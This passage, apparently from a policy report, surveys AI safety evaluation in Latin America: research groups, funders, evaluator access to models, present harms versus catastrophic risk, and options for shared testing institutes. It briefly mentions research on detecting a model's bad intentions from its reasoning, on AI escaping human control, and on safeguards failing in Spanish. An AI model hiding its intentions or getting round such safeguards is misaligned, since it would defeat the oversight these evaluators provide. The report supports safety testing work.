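| Expert meeting in Mexico City, September 2025 | Discussion among specialists | No |

The declarations commit governments to ethical principles and closer cooperation. Officials who want a joint project can cite them, but the declarations don't create a laboratory or require anyone to fund one. The next declaration could be more useful if it committed each signatory to something small and checkable, such as providing five native speakers for a shared test.

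The CENIA and CEPAL index compares countries on infrastructure, talent, research, adoption and governance, and Chile, Brazil and Uruguay usually rank highest. A country can score well because it has fast internet, many AI graduates and a national strategy, even if nobody there has tested a chatbot for safety. CENIA and CEPAL could add an indicator for the number of safety evaluations published in each country. The data would cost little to collect, and governments that care about their ranking would have a reason to pay for tests.

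Development banks may have more influence than ministers' meetings because the banks decide what to finance. For example, a bank lending a health ministry $20 million for digital services that include a chatbot could require the ministry to spend 1% of the loan, $200,000, on testing the chatbot with local patients' questions before launch. At the $15 an hour that EspanStereo's raters earned, $50,000 would buy more than 3,300 hours of scoring by local people, leaving $150,000 for doctors, lawyers and technical staff. The ministry could use fAIr LAC's guides to decide what to ask, but in a self-assessment it would also supply the answers.

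### Research groups

Latin America has strong university departments in machine learning and language technology. But no university there has a permanent technical AI safety laboratory, with its own professors and computing power, to study how to control advanced models or test them for dangerous abilities. Researchers do this work in smaller groups, often in their spare time.

The largest such community is probably BAISH, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded. It has about 200 members and is closely linked to the University of Buenos Aires. Members take courses with the British training organisation BlueDot Impact, reproduce recent experiments in weekly workshops and present papers to one another. A related programme, AI Safety Argentina, gives students six months of mentoring and a stipend.

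BAISH members have also researched whether people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning, and whether a debate between two models helps a weaker judge find the right answer. Other work has aimed to make tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more reliable. Much of this research began at hackathons or appeared at workshops, sometimes with co-authors abroad. A weekend is enough to test an idea, but building a reliable benchmark takes months, and someone has to maintain it afterwards.

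Most of these subjects are not specific to Argentina, but the skills carry over. A student who has learned to check an automated judge can also check one on answers in Rioplatense Spanish. Researchers and teachers collected the stereotypes in HESEIA in Córdoba, a day's travel from Buenos Aires. A joint project could combine the Buenos Aires group's technical skills with the Córdoba group's local knowledge.

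The Federal University of Goiás in Brazil produced MiJaBench, Latin America's most substantial safety benchmark. An AI centre in Goiás is to receive R$78 million and expand its activities, according to Gullino (2026), in *Os planos de expansão de centro de IA em Goiás*. That is almost twice the planned budget of the national transparency centre. It is unclear whether any of the money will fund safety evaluation or go to the researchers who built MiJaBench.

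Other groups mainly train people or bring them together. They include LANAIS (a Latin American AI safety network), AI Safety México and AI Safety Brazil, whose interests range from bias to catastrophic risk. None of them appears to have published a large test of a widely used model. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research organisation based in Spain, writes in Spanish about global catastrophic risks and also covers Latin America.

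Much of the locally grounded work comes from people who may not call their field AI safety. Computational linguists in Bogotá built SESGO, fact-checkers at Chequeado tested chatbots' answers about politics, and researchers linked to the Argentine digital rights organisation Fundación Vía Libre led HESEIA. A government that looked for evaluators only among groups with "AI safety" in their names would miss the teams with the most relevant experience.

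Two of the region's best-known training programmes have closed. Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, introduced students to the field, and the AI Futures Fellowship brought researchers to ITAM, a private university in Mexico City. The oldest such efforts began only in 2022, so the region has few senior specialists who can supervise newcomers. Many who gain experience move to institutions in the United States or Britain.

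Latin American researchers who move abroad can still help colleagues at home obtain funding, advice and contacts with developers. But a Colombian evaluator in London can give only limited help to a hospital in Medellín that needs its chatbot checked every time the supplier changes the model.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the main funder of programmes that train AI safety researchers in the region. Its grants for this purpose probably total about $800,000. Manifund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds have given smaller amounts. All four funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and gives high priority to catastrophic risks.

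More money goes to building AI than to evaluating it. CAF and Amazon Web Services supported Latam-GPT. National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research in general, but none appears to have a budget line specifically for safety. Safety researchers can apply for general AI grants, but they compete with projects that promise new products or faster diagnoses.

These programmes are fragile because they depend on a few donors. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, money from its founder's charities disappeared, and effective altruism groups in Latin America had to cancel outreach. Foreign funding can also make universities and ministries suspect that the groups are promoting someone else's priorities, which makes it harder to find local partners who could replace that funding.

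Refusing the money would leave most of these groups with very little. They can reduce the suspicion by disclosing their grants and choosing their own research subjects. They would also be safer with several modest sources of income. One could be a contract to test a bank's chatbot, provided the bank couldn't block publication of serious faults. Such a contract would also show that someone in the region values the work.

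Groups that test for local harms struggle to keep their tests up to date because most research grants pay for a new dataset but not for updating it when, for example, the law changes. A science council could help by offering small annual grants to maintain tests that other researchers use.

### Access to the models

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an American non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work inside the company within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

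No evaluator based in Latin America appears to have comparable terms with either company. Researchers there rely on public interfaces and open models. Where developers' programmes for outside researchers are available, they can provide free credits or permission to send harmful prompts, but they don't let researchers see how the company works.

Public access is enough for many local tests, including SESGO. For example, anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about abortion law in Colombia, compare its answer with the law and publish the result.

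Inside access is important when testers want to know why a system fails. If a chatbot answers a dangerous request in Chilean slang, an outsider can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request or a filter failed to block the answer. An embedded evaluator might be able to switch the filter off and repeat the test. Inside access could also let testers check an unreleased model, so the developer can fix faults before they reach users.

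Developers have reasons to limit such access. Each additional person could leak trade secrets or dangerous information, and a small group in Buenos Aires may not be able to meet the security requirements. However, some of the advantages don't depend on working in San Francisco. METR or Apollo Research could include Spanish in the scope of its agreements and hire Latin American specialists to write prompts and judge answers, which would not require access to the model's internals.

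A large government customer could also negotiate its own terms for testing. If Brazil's health ministry bought a chatbot for millions of patients, it could ask for early access to each new version and a month to test it in Portuguese. Honduras or Paraguay would have less bargaining power alone, which is one argument for buying or testing jointly.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Latin American evaluators have few people and little money, so they have to choose what to test. They disagree about whether to prioritize catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone cause a pandemic or escaping human control.

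Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention, money and legitimacy from people whom AI already harms. They see this talk as an expression of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. In Latin America, public debate about AI is mostly about discrimination, surveillance, jobs and dependence on foreign companies. For the people affected, such as a migrant rejected by a hiring tool, these problems are more immediate than a hypothetical superintelligence.

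Latin Americans also have a practical reason to concentrate on present harms, since nobody else may test for the errors that affect their region. American and British institutes already test advanced models for help with weapons, but they are unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives a Peruvian woman the right emergency number.

People who prioritize catastrophic risk reply that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would spread beyond the countries that built the model and harm Latin American countries, which often have weaker hospitals and computer security. They also argue that foreign tests may miss failures in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. If a safeguard fails in Spanish, an attacker anywhere can exploit it with a translation tool.

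The evidence for this last argument is mixed. The four models that Ford and colleagues tested were, on average, slightly safer in Mexican Spanish than in English, so using Spanish does not generally get around safeguards. But their scenarios didn't test for detailed help with biological weapons, and public results on such help in Spanish are very hard to find. A few careful tests of this would be more useful than another general claim that safety is weaker outside English.

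The two priorities do not always compete for the same money. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction probably wouldn't pay for a test of stereotypes about *cuarteto* music if BAISH turned the grant down. But the priorities do compete within a public centre's budget. If Brazil's transparency centre had 15 testers and assigned five of them to weapons, only ten would be left to examine hiring tools and medical chatbots.

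Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 account of "gradual disempowerment" appeals to people on both sides. It describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI makes their participation less necessary, even if no machine seizes power. The argument resembles an older Latin American concern that countries lose control of their own decisions when they depend on foreign capital and technology.

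This shared concern is hard to turn into a benchmark. An evaluator could start with a narrower test, using a practice run to check whether a ministry could still pay pensions correctly if its foreign AI supplier withdrew the service for a month. The result would matter both to people who fear dependence on Californian companies and to those who fear losing control to machines.

It makes sense for most Latin American evaluators to spend more time on local harms than on catastrophic risks, because they have local knowledge that foreign institutes lack. They can contribute to work on catastrophic risks mainly by checking translations, adapting prompts and judging whether an answer in Spanish or Portuguese would help an attacker. Specialists in biology or computer security would have to do part of that work under strict controls, because publishing a good test could spread dangerous information.

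### A national institute, a regional one or joint work

The budgets of existing institutes give some idea of what a national one would cost. In 2024 Singapore's institute had about $7.5 million a year, and South Korea planned to spend $7.2 to 14.4 million a year on one with at least 30 staff. Britain's had more than $65 million a year, roughly 80 times the total Coefficient Giving has probably granted for AI safety training in Latin America. Salaries are lower in most of the region, and an institute that tested mainly for local harms would need less computing power.

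| | National institute | Shared regional institute | Joint work with existing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest for each country | Shared, but with extra coordination | Lowest, since a few staff could begin |
| Access to models | Good for a large market, weak for a small one | Stronger bargaining position | Depends on the partner's agreements |
| Independence | Exposed to changes of government | Harder for one government to control | The partner may choose the subjects |
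| Local knowledge | Strongest in its own country | Broad, but may favour large countries | Depends on who writes and scores the tests |

Brazil is the strongest candidate for a national institute. It has a market of more than 200 million people, experienced researchers and a regulator with technical staff, and it is the only Latin American country whose main language is Portuguese. It would still have to protect the institute from political interference. Mexico abolished its independent data protection institute in 2025, so legal independence alone may not be enough. A budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish results would make interference harder to hide.

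Smaller countries would save more by sharing tests. As an illustration, suppose the software, general prompts and scoring methods for a test cost $500,000, and local prompts and legal review cost another $50,000 in each country. Ten countries working separately would pay $5.5 million. If they shared the $500,000 part, they would pay $1 million in total, or $100,000 each. Each country would still need its own reviewers, such as Hondurans to check the Honduran answers.

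A regional institute could also negotiate with developers on behalf of more than 400 million Spanish speakers, but governments would have to agree on where to put it, who would pay for it and which harms to prioritize. They might avoid politically sensitive subjects such as abortion, or delay results that embarrass one member. CEPAL or a development bank could host a small team without a new treaty, although a bank that finances AI projects shouldn't have the final say over tests of those projects.

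Joint work with existing institutes could start soonest. Kenya's team, which had no large national laboratory behind it, added Kiswahili and local fraud tasks to the network's tests. A group from Chile, Colombia or Mexico could do the same for Spanish if the network's members let it take part. Spain could help through the EU or provide speakers of Peninsular Spanish for comparison.

The Latin American partner risks being limited to translating finished English tests, with no say in what they measure. A fair agreement would let it write a fixed share of the prompts, choose the local scoring guide and publish its own results. The foreign institute's priorities may also change. Britain has already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and an institute that concentrates on national security may have little interest in whether AI gives wrong advice about public services.

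Joint work should probably come first, with Brazil building its own institute and Spanish-speaking countries sharing a collection of tests before deciding whether they need a shared institute. A first round in Spanish could cover Colombia, Mexico and Argentina, which have different laws and regional varieties of the language. If each team wrote 300 prompts and exchanged a different 100 with each of the other two, the countries could compare results on shared questions, and each would keep 100 prompts that make sense only in its own country.
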